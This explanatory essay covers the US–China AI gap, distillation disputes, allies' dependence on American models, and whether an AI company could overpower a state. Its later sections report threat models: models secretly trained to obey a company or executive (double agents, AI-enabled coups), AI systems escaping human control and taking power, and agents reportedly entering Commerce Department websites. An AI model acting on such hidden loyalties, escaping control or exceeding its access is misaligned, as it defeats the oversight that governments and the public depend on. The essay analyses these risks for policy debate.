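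The Cairo Review warns of gradual damage if officials keep adding requirements until engineers lose the freedom to experiment. The new export rules could show whether that happens. Alibaba plans models with 5–10 trillion parameters, far above the proposed threshold, so nearly every future flagship might need some form of permission before its weights go abroad. Automatic licensing could reduce this to paperwork. If approval took two months instead, Chinese models' average lag behind American ones would grow from seven months to nine, at least for foreign customers who want to run the models themselves.

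## When a company's lead becomes its country's lead

When a model from Anthropic or OpenAI tops a ranking, newspapers tend to report that the United States is ahead of China. The country gains from the model only if its government can get access to it and its businesses and armed forces adopt it before foreign rivals copy it, so the length of the lead matters.

### What the 2.7% measures

American AI companies attracted 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones in 2025, yet the best American model was only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese model in March 2026. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) compared the two gaps and asked whether China had found a way to compete without the money.

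The 2.7% comes from Arena, a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Software turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. Stanford HAI exported the scores in March, when Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 1,503 points and ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview had 1,464. The 39-point gap was 2.7% of the ByteDance model's score.

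The percentage means very little because Arena's scale has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every score, the models would be as good as before, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. The 39-point gap is more informative. Under the usual formula for chess ratings, the chance that a voter prefers the higher-rated model is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−39/400)), or about 56%. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was five points behind OpenAI's best model, the same formula gave about 51%.

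A 56% preference is a small edge, but Arena is poor at separating strong models. Many of its voters ask everyday questions that both models answer well, so a large difference in skill at long programming tasks might hardly affect the votes. Stanford HAI also cites research suggesting that some companies rank well partly because they have adapted to the site.

According to The Next Web, the gap has collapsed from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023. Those older figures come from benchmarks, not Arena votes, so part of the apparent collapse is due to the change in how the gap is measured.

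### A lead of about half a year

Later measurements from 2026 differ. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports figures from Bloomberg Intelligence, a research firm. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a Chinese state newspaper's view. Free Press Journal's *AI Power Concentrated In Private Firms Poses Strategic Challenge For Western Governments* compares two estimates of DeepSeek's V4 Pro model, one from CAISI and one from DeepSeek.

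| Measurement | American lead |
|---|---|
| Arena votes, March | 2.7% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, May | 9% |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, June | 6% |
| China Daily, October | About 3% |
| Artificial Analysis index, late November | 38% |
| Epoch AI's index, average since 2023 | 7 months |
| CAISI's tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own tests of V4 Pro | About 2 months |

The 38% comes from applying Stanford HAI's method to the November scores of 65 and 47. Each index has its own scale, so the figure doesn't mean that the American lead grew fourteenfold after March. Estimates in months are easier to compare, since they all measure how long ago an American model did equally well. DeepSeek's own estimate is the outlier, and it is based on tests that DeepSeek chose. CFR puts Moonshot's Kimi K3 about six months behind in hacking ability, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on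 American chips* puts the best Chinese models six and a half months behind across dozens of tests.

Claims that China has caught up often compare a new Chinese model with an American one that is no longer the best. In June 2026, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.ai, matched models like Claude Opus 4.8 at agent work. Anthropic had released the stronger Fable 5 earlier that month.

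The true lead may be somewhat longer than these estimates, because they date models by their public release. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese developers seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds about two months to the lead to account for this difference.

The 23-fold difference in funding overstates the difference in resources, because it leaves out Chinese state funds and whatever Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance spend from their own revenue. Compute is a better guide. The leading American developers have about 16 times as much of it as the Chinese ones, even counting machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capability has risen with compute in the past, IFP calculated that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months, but the actual lead is roughly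 half that.

IFP's estimate also implies that spending more on compute extends a lead only slightly. Sixteen times the compute is four doublings, so each doubling is worth a little over three months. If American developers doubled their compute again while Chinese developers' compute stayed the same, the American lead would grow by only about three more months.

### Getting the model into government

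A state does not automatically get to use the best model built on its territory. The Defense Department says it was not using Claude for "war activities" in November, when Claude topped the Artificial Analysis index.

The quarrel probably did little to reduce the American military's capability, because other American developers were also ahead of the best Chinese one. On Arena in March, too, OpenAI was the fourth-placed American company, and its model was still 17 points above that of ByteDance, the top Chinese company. A country with only one leading developer would have to give in to it or use a worse model.

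Governments may also hesitate to use a strong model their own companies built. China Books Review's *Before parity* points out that nobody knows how well an AI as capable as Anthropic's Mythos would follow China's strict rules on ideology. If Beijing doubted its control over such models, it might prefer to build "good-enough" AI into equipment for factories and the army.

### Adoption may take longer than the lead lasts

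Emanuele Rossi, whose article the Free Press Journal summarises, argues that an advantage in AI may run out before Western governments can turn it into working military systems. The Defense Department set a 180-day deadline for removing Claude, which is about as long as the American lead over China.

A leader that keeps releasing better models does not lose its advantage after six months, though. Its advantage depends on how quickly each side adopts new models. Suppose China is seven months behind and its army takes three months to put a new model to work, while the American army takes nine. American soldiers would then be using models nine months old, and Chinese soldiers would be using models equivalent to American ones from ten months ago. The slower American bureaucracy would have reduced the country's lead from seven months to one.

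*How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026), a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, divides the competition into three races: to build the most advanced AI, to spread it through the economy, and to find uses for it. Bego expects China and smaller countries to be better placed in the last two. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding, whom Bego cites, argues from history that spreading a technology matters more than inventing it. In his account, the United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century because it trained many ordinary engineers who could use new machinery across the economy, although other countries led in much of the science.

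Adoption figures give this argument some support. The Next Web reports that the United States ranks 24th in the world in generative AI use, at 28.3% of people, compared with 61% in Singapore and 54% in the United Arab Emirates, neither of which has a frontier developer. China installed about 295,000 industrial robots in the most recent period on record, almost nine times as many as the United States.

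But most of those robots do not run on frontier models, so they are better evidence of China's manufacturing strength than of its use of AI. Qian complains that people who fear China's advantage in adoption often mistake ambitions in government plans for achievements. The six leading Chinese developers also together take in only about a tenth of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Revenue understates the use of open-weight models, which people can use without paying the developer, but a tenfold gap still suggests that far more businesses consider American AI worth paying for.

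The argument for adoption would be much weaker if AI began to speed up AI research dramatically. Segal warns that if advanced models can rapidly improve themselves, followers may never catch up, however well they use the models they have. A small lead would then grow, whereas the technologies in Ding's history could not improve themselves. Nobody has yet shown that such rapid self-improvement is happening, and China's lag has stayed close to its long-run average.

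### How rivals copy a lead

Rivals can copy a model by training their own on its answers, a technique called distillation that doesn't require stealing the model's weights. They can pick which skills to transfer by choosing the prompts (CNAS, 2026). Distillation is ordinary and often legitimate. For example, Black Forest Labs, an image-generation company, used it to make smaller versions of its own premium model.

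In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax allegedly accounted for roughly 13 million of them and concentrated on coding by agents. In September, Anthropic attributed a campaign of 151 million exchanges to Alibaba. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all judged such use to be a breach of their terms of service. Those terms are contracts, but they would probably be hard to enforce against Chinese companies in American courts.

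*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, quotes the Chinese analyst Tian Feng, who calls the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that developers everywhere use distillation. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes it as a widely accepted technique that Washington has begun to treat as theft. Both are right that distillation is common practice, but Anthropic's complaint is about fake accounts and competitors training on its product without permission. The evidence that this happened comes mostly from Anthropic.

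IFP estimates that distillation recovers about six and a half months of the 13-month lag that China's shortage of compute should cause. ChinaTalk thinks the total benefit of following closely is a bit larger. These estimates rest on little evidence. Followers can also buy specialised training data months later at a fraction of the price, and learn about methods that have already worked. Epoch AI gives the example of a small academic team that nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's protein-folding model, within seven months of its release.

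American developers have begun to hide their models' full reasoning, which is valuable training material. Anthropic told reporters in October that its new safeguards had cut the reasoning distillers extract by 90–99%, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. OpenAI says its testers now recover hidden reasoning less than 1% of the time, down from 54%. The protection is weakest for coding agents, because customers have to see the files an agent edits and the tests it runs. If IFP is right and the safeguards hold, China's lag should grow noticeably during 2027. That would be the best test so far of how much Chinese developers depended on American models.

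Open-weight models spread even more easily. Since January 2026, the best have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, according to Epoch AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the United States cannot stop frontier AI from spreading through export controls. Woodward and Rogoyski recall that the United States tried to treat strong encryption as a weapon in the 1990s and failed because anyone could copy the software. The comparison fits published weights well but fits the making of new models less well, because writing encryption software did not require 100,000 scarce chips.

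Open weights also let American businesses benefit from Chinese research. Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all run Chinese models on local servers, according to El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Spanish version of a Bloomberg Businessweek article. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model. Its founder said he would use Anthropic if cost were not a problem.

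Businessweek and the testing company Vals AI asked seven models to build the same online coffee shop. Most of the sites worked fully, but the costs varied widely:

| Model | Developer | Cost of building the site |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Anthropic | $48.99 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | $11.91 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | OpenAI | $4.35 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | Alibaba | $4.08 |

OpenAI's budget model cost about as much as Alibaba's, so Chinese companies are not the only ones selling cheap models. The test was also too easy to show what customers gain by paying for a more expensive model. But a lot of commercial work is about as easy as the test, and for that work a company's lead at the frontier brings its country little benefit.

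### Allies under another country's law

These problems are worst for countries without a frontier developer, because their access depends on a foreign company and on the government that can give it orders. When Washington's June order led Anthropic to switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning and generally had no contractual remedy. Their plans for interruptions covered a supplier's technical failure but not a shutdown under a legal order, which the supplier could not fix.

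European politicians reacted within a day. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic*, a Romanian round-up, quotes Bruno Retailleau, a candidate for the French presidency, warning that a nation dependent on others for its technology can be disconnected overnight. Al Carns, who had just resigned as Britain's armed forces minister, said British companies had been testing the model and hospitals had been piloting it. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, blamed Britain for high energy prices and for putting safety ahead of opportunity. The Dutch far-right leader Geert Wilders wrote that he wanted Claude Fable 5 back.

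Most of these people were out of office and could call for independence without having to pay for it. People in office were worried too. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, said Europe could not remain an open market for technology that others design, finance and control, and President Macron said European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. At the G7 summit in Évian a few days later, leaders discussed a more modest idea, a "trusted partner" status that would let allies keep using the American models, according to Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* (2026).

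That status would solve the immediate problem, but the US government would still make the decision. The June order ended within weeks, and as far as public reports show, allied governments received no standing guarantee.

### The choices open to allies

France's AI and Digital Council, an advisory body, wants Europe to buy European AI, with tax incentives for companies that do, and to keep funding frontier research. According to Clubic's *Scandalisé par les restrictions des modèles Fable 5 et Mythos 5*, it also warns that a data centre on French soil does not protect its users from an American order, because the American company running the software must obey American law wherever the machines are. The council therefore wants public computing centres to serve European developers first.

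Woodward and Rogoyski recommend combining several partial protections: negotiated guarantees of access, domestic computers that can run models, open-weight models in reserve, computing shared within a region, and long-term investment in skilled people. They also recommend basic cybersecurity, because most successful attacks still exploit ordinary failings such as unpatched software. The guarantees are the weakest of these protections, since a government that fears for its security can break a promise to an ally.

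Satellite navigation shows how allies respond when they doubt such promises. For years the United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal, and it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance. But a European equivalent of Claude would be a permanent expense, because a frontier model is out of date within months, while navigation satellites work for many years. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) compares AI to military aircraft. A country that buys foreign jets gets real military power but always depends on the seller for the next generation. Most American allies have accepted that arrangement for fighters, and they will probably accept a similar one for AI.

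Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that rivals will get around any single point of control, so the United States and its partners should use several, including thresholds on computing power and limits on access to running models. Helping to design these controls would give allies a say in them, but if Washington designed them alone, the limits on access would leave allied customers more exposed than they were in June.

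Allies could also turn to China. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicts that some countries will, and CEPA says European and Asian customers are already looking for less erratic suppliers. The timing helped Chinese developers, because in late June foreign customers could not use Fable 5 but could download GLM-5.2, which matched the older Claude models still on sale. Future Chinese releases are less certain now that Beijing has proposed licences for exporting the largest models. There is also little hard evidence that customers are leaving American AI in large numbers.

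### National assets or global businesses

American developers often present their own success as a success for their country or for democracies in general. Anthropic says that in a good outcome for 2028, democracies lead in model intelligence, adoption and global distribution, and it asks policymakers to further restrict China's access to chips and to disrupt distillation. Bego calls the closer ties between AI companies and national-security agencies "patriotic tech", and warns that these ties may make other countries trust the companies less.

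Anthropic's interests and the US government's largely coincide on distillation and chip sales to China, because both want Chinese rivals to be slower. Not every American company agrees. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, called the export controls a failure in 2025.

Companies and governments disagree more over who may buy the models. A government worried about security may want to keep the best model at home, but a developer needs customers everywhere to pay for the next one. FrenchWeb's *Le jour où la Silicon Valley a compris qu'elle n'était pas souveraine* argues that the June order shocked American labs more than Europe, because their valuations are based on access to a world market that Washington had just shown it could close. At Évian, Amodei, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who compete for the same customers and researchers, all called for cooperation between democracies.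 They may well believe in it, but it would also keep their markets open.

Both descriptions are partly right, but at different times. In ordinary business these companies behave like any global firm and sell to whoever pays. In a conflict with Washington they are American, because most of their staff, data centres and assets are within the US government's reach and the companies could not move them in time. The national-asset view is wrong if it means that a company will pass on the benefits of its lead to the country as reliably as it obeys orders. The government can order a company to withdraw a model from foreigners in an evening, but an order cannot make American businesses and agencies use the model well.

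The phrase "the country's lead" also hides disagreements between companies within the country. Businessweek reports that the Trump administration might ban Chinese models, which would probably be unpopular with the American businesses that rely on them. A ban would bring Anthropic and OpenAI more customers, while Polsia might again face a bill of $1 million a month.

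## Could an AI company become more powerful than a state

Whether an AI company could become more powerful than a state depends partly on the state. When the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners in June 2026, the company obeyed within hours, and its foreign users, including governments, could only complain. A company that takes orders from Washington may still have a great deal of power over a smaller country that relies on it.

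### A kind of sovereignty

The political analyst Ian Bremmer goes further, writing in *Foreign Affairs* that technology companies already exercise "a form of sovereignty" over digital space, a fast-growing realm beyond the reach of regulators. Segal, who quotes him, adds that the companies could set technical and safety standards that limit what governments can later require. The standards body that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are planning could have that effect.

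Developers act somewhat like governments within their own products. They decide which requests a model refuses, who may hold an account, and when to withdraw a model that other businesses rely on. Piergiuseppe Fortunato, an economist at the UN's trade and development body, argues in *Big Tech and Populism Share a Common Enemy* (Social Europe, 2026) that such choices become a form of governing once banks, hospitals, schools and ministries run on the models.

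"Sovereignty" still overstates a developer's power, because a sovereign has final authority, whereas a government with power over a developer can overrule the developer's rules. Beijing already sets the share of forbidden questions that a Chinese model must refuse, and the European Commission can order a model off the market. Bremmer's description fits best in countries whose regulators are weak, or whose orders a foreign company can ignore without serious consequences.

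Even the largest companies are small beside the largest states. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns as much as 1% of the world's GDP, while the top country earns up to a quarter. But OpenAI researchers thought in February 2026 that private spending on advanced AI plausibly exceeded the military research budgets of nearly every country. This spending would give companies power over states only if the AI they paid for could do some of what armies and police do.

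### The company that had an army

In a Bloomberg column, Gautam Mukunda compares AI developers with the British East India Company, founded in 1600. The company minted coins, collected taxes, ran courts and kept about 260,000 soldiers, roughly twice as many as the British army, who swore loyalty to the company and not to the Crown. It won the right to tax Bengal in 1765 and raised taxes during the famine of 1769–70, which killed at least a million people and perhaps as many as ten million. In the 1770s, nearly a quarter of British MPs owned its shares or took its money.

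After the Indian uprising of 1857, Britain nationalised the East India Company and seized its lands and army. This is good evidence that a home government can defeat even an armed company, but Mukunda stresses the harm of waiting, since the company had by then ruled much of India for a century.

A company can overpower one state while remaining subject to another. The East India Company defeated Indian rulers, but it held its privileges under charters that Parliament could change. Parliament began to supervise the company in 1773, when it needed a government loan, and in 1784 set up a board to oversee its rule. The British state could therefore control the company long before 1857, but it was slow to do so, and protecting Indians was seldom its main purpose. People in countries without a frontier developer have more reason to worry about this precedent than Americans do.

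AI companies have no soldiers, subjects or territory. Mukunda suggests that drones may make a quarter of a million soldiers unnecessary, and points to OpenAI's partnership with the defence firm Anduril to counter enemy drones. But that work serves the American military, so it is evidence of OpenAI's closeness to the state more than of any ability to fight it.

Mukunda's political evidence is better. AI billionaires spent more than $29 million on the Manhattan congressional primary in which Alex Bores lost. The winner had co-sponsored the same state AI safety bill as Bores, so the industry got little for its money. Mukunda thinks the spending worked anyway, because every American politician now knows that the industry will spend millions against a candidate it dislikes. The effect is probably weaker than he suggests, because Anthropic's money went to the other side, and a politician who offends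 one developer may gain the support of another.

Daily Sabah's *Techno-oligarchy* compares SpaceX, whose Starlink satellites can keep armies in contact on the battlefield, to the East India Company, and describes SpaceX as far more powerful and much less open to outside control. Yet SpaceX needed permission from the Federal Communications Commission to launch up to a million satellites for an orbital computing system, and received it on 25 November, according to IBTimes UK's *Former Clinton Official Warns Trump Could Concentrate Power Among Tech Billionaires* (2026). The East India Company also started with a government's permission, and such permission does little to restrain a company if the government stops checking how the company uses it.

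### How a company could pull away

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) how a company could gain power without starting with an army. The route begins with dependence on AI. Just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars, people will increasingly need AI to protect themselves from AI. Software developers already need it to find and patch flaws before attackers exploit them. Later, auditors may need it to counter automated fraud, and police may need drones to stop assassins' drones.

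This assumes that older defences will fail against AI attacks. That is most plausible for hacking, which models such as Mythos are already very good at. It is much more speculative for another of Cotra's examples, propaganda that could persuade people "of virtually anything".

Depending on AI does not yet mean depending on one company. Cotra notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have been within a few months of one another for the last couple of years, and that ChatGPT and Claude are fairly interchangeable. A customer in a dispute with one developer can switch to another, as the Defense Department did.

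Most importantly, she expects AI to speed up AI research enormously once it reaches "AI research parity", roughly the point at which it does the research as well as people do. A company a few months ahead at that point could become vastly more capable than its competitors, because those months would bring much more progress.

If AI made research ten times as fast, a competitor three months behind would trail by as much progress as developers now make in 30 months, more than four times the average gap between Chinese and American models. If research only doubled in speed, the same three months would equal six months of today's progress. Anthropic said in August that its research had not yet doubled in speed. Cotra herself says the outcome depends heavily on the speed of this takeoff.

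A fast takeoff also needs enough chips. Agents that think of experiments ten times as fast still have to wait for machines to run them, and Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their chips, partly from companies that compete with them. On the other hand, competitors might not be able to catch up in the usual ways. They cannot distil a model that its developer does not release, and fewer people would take ideas to another company if agents did most of the research.

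Cotra then describes two ways the leading company could use its advantage to gain power over a state. It could train its AI to obey the company or its chief executive and then sell it to the police and the military, so that the government would in effect depend on foreign double agents. Or it could keep the AI and use "a vast army of superintelligent labor" to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

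The double-agent route assumes that a government would install a model whose loyalties it could not check. This is a reasonable assumption, because the government itself says the Defense Department cannot evaluate AI models the way it evaluates hardware. Anthropic cannot alter or switch off the Claude models on military networks, but this would not protect the military from a model made disloyal in training. The weapons route depends on more conditions. A cyberweapon requires only computers, but most other weapons require factories, materials and tests that outsiders might notice, and the company would have to finish before its competitors reached the same level.

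### What a state can do to a company

An AI company's directors live within reach of the police, its money is in banks that obey court orders, and its data centres stand on a state's territory and use as much electricity as a city. A government that believed a developer was preparing to seize power could arrest its leaders, freeze its accounts, cut off its electricity and seize its servers. It could also send orders to the cloud companies that own the machines OpenAI and Anthropic use.

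A company that defied the state would also lose the protection of the law. Anthropic could resist the Defense Department because a federal judge granted it an injunction. Its contracts and patents are valuable only while courts enforce them, and so are its shares, which make up much of its researchers' pay. *Extreme power concentration a map and research directions* argues that political power follows from economic, military and ideological power but can also redistribute them. A legislature can tax a company, break it up or nationalise it.

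A government can use these powers only if it notices the danger in time, and this year's record is not encouraging. An independent laboratory, rather than the government, found that OpenAI's agents had got into Commerce Department websites.

A government that shuts down an AI company also loses the use of its AI. The Defense Department gave itself six months to replace Claude, and it could do so because other developers' models were nearly as good. If the leading company were far ahead, shutting it down might leave the country's computer networks undefended against foreign attackers. Seizing the company would avoid this only if its engineers or its AI cooperated.

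Finally, Dean Ball argues in *These Parchment Barriers* that power has always rested on the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, police, officials and the taxpayers who fund them. Ball leads a policy team at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity. Autonomous weapons could let a state use force without willing soldiers, and it could fund itself from the output of data centres instead of taxes on wages. Ball wants a balance in which no single actor or small group can dominate the others.

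A chief executive who wanted to seize power today would need hundreds of employees to help or keep quiet, and some would go to the authorities. Employees have already blocked smaller decisions, as when OpenAI's president cancelled a $25 million political donation after staff objected. AI agents that did the employees' work would remove this check.

*AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 study by the research group Forethought, describes how a few executives or officials could use advanced AI to seize power. They could deploy AI that obeys them personally, or secretly train a model to be loyal to them while it appears to serve everyone. They could also keep the strongest model for their own use and cite security or productivity as the reason. Presidents and chief executives could both use these methods, so strengthening the state is only a partial answer to the power of AI companies.

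### The 23% estimate

Most of this debate is qualitative, but *Paths to extreme power concentration*, an essay Forethought published on 26 November 2026, gives a set of probabilities. The essay, by a writer who posts online as nonplus, puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23%. That figure is conditional on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arriving this century and on developers solving the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what their controllers intend.

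Routes that involve only an AI company's leader account for about 8 of the 23 percentage points. nonplus keeps this figure low mainly because the company's own government can notice that the company is gaining too much power and is strong enough to intervene. Most of the total involves a head of government. The two largest routes are an autocracy that overtakes the democracies in AI and a democratic head of government who teams up with a leading AI company.

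The numbers combine gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates. Such a model can expose inconsistencies in someone's beliefs, but it cannot improve the guesses behind them. nonplus gives wide ranges, and the ranking of the routes is more useful than the exact figures. Even the ranking would change if governments turned out to be worse than assumed at seeing what companies are doing.

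The two conditions also lower the overall risk that the essay implies. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that both hold would put the risk of a takeover by a small group at about 11.5%, and the risk of a takeover by a company alone at 4%.

That calculation leaves out the cases in which developers fail to solve alignment and the AI systems take power themselves, leaving neither the company nor the state in charge. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, who co-invented the standard method of training models on human feedback and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, says he thinks the odds of an AI takeover would be roughly even if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He warns that out-of-control models could try to overthrow a government as early as next year.

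Other forecasters worry more about chief executives. *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (2025), by the team behind the AI 2027 scenarios, calls it all too plausible that a chief executive could effectively become dictator of the world. This happens in neither AI 2027 scenario. In one, the AIs escape human control. In the other, the government partly nationalises AI first, and the chief executive becomes one of several members of a committee that oversees AI. The team considers that much power in one committee undesirable too.

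Rose Hadshar, who wrote the 80,000 Hours profile, reports in *New 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* that some researchers fear the head of an AI laboratory and others fear a head of state. There is no record of similar events that could settle the question.

### A company and a head of government together

The government is the main obstacle in the routes to power that nonplus describes for companies, and a company working with a president would largely avoid it. The company could supply AI that never refuses an order, and the president could supply legal authority, contracts and protection from investigators.

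Fortunato suggests that populist leaders and large technology firms might be drawn together because the leaders often treat regulators, independent courts and international bodies as obstacles to decisive action, while the firms can see them as obstacles to growth. David Rothkopf, a commerce official under President Clinton, warned on 2 December that President Trump risks concentrating political and economic power in the hands of technology billionaires. He cited federal approvals for two of Elon Musk's companies. IBTimes UK cautions that neither approval, by itself, shows improper favour or intervention by the president.

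The government blacklisted Anthropic this February and forced it to withdraw two models in June, which is evidence against a general alliance. But the route needs only one willing company, and a government that punishes a developer for refusing its terms gives the others a reason to be accommodating.

A reader called Linch replied to Cotra's essay that partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state. Under nationalisation, the executive branch might decide what the most capable AI systems aim for and when to release them. Linch finds this worrying too, because it would concentrate power in the executive branch instead of a company.

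### Proposed safeguards

Cotra doubts that governments could reliably keep several companies level with each other. A tight race would also leave less time for safety work. She prefers requiring companies to sell any model they use internally and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. A third party would have to check both.

Compulsory sales would let governments and competitors defend themselves with the best AI available, but would also spread dangerous abilities. A law that put Mythos on general sale, for example, would have given attackers access too. A narrower duty to give the model to government testers and defenders would avoid some of this risk, but it would also give officials more power.

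Training a model to obey the law would make it harder for a company's chief executive to use it in a coup, but it would favour whoever writes and interprets the law. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" of Claude showed how much the law can allow. Such a model might still need rules for when a president orders something that a court has not yet considered.

In September, a CBS interviewer asked Anthropic's Dario Amodei whether he would give AI technology up to the government, and he answered "to the right combination of governments". He said he was unsure about handing it over but favoured joint governance by democracies, arguing that a single government could abuse AI as easily as a single company could. He expected joint governance to take years.

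Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* objects that Amodei also thinks extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. If he is right about both, companies would have the technology long before any joint body existed to govern it. The newsletter also doubts that he would ever accept being fully subordinate to governments. But Anthropic did accept a subordinate position in June, when it obeyed the Commerce Department's order despite objecting to it.

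### Signs to look for

Cotra's argument and the case for the state predict different things, and outsiders could observe many of them:

| What to watch | Would suggest a company is pulling away | Would suggest the state can hold it |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the leading developers | It widens with each release | It stays at a few months |
| Speed of research | Progress becomes several times faster | Agents do more of the work, but progress speeds up only modestly |
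| The best models | Developers keep them in-house for longer | Government testers get them early |
| Military suppliers | No competitor can replace the leader | The military can drop any one of them |
| Government orders | A company refuses one and goes unpunished | Companies obey, or win in court |
| Hardware | The leader owns its chips and power supply | It rents them from others |

In December 2026 most of these signs suggest that the state is still more powerful. The leading developers are close in capability, the military replaced Claude, and OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their machines. The evidence on in-house models is mixed. American developers often keep their best models in-house for months, but some share early versions with government testers. Faster research would probably be the earliest warning, but the companies produce nearly all the measurements of it.

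None of the signs in the right-hand column would rule out an alliance between a company and a head of government, since a company in such an alliance could obey every order. Signs of an alliance could include a president letting one favoured developer skip safety tests that its competitors must pass, or reserving that developer's strongest model for a few loyal officials. Officials might also remove staff who ask what instructions the model follows. Congress and the courts could investigate any of these if they learned of them.
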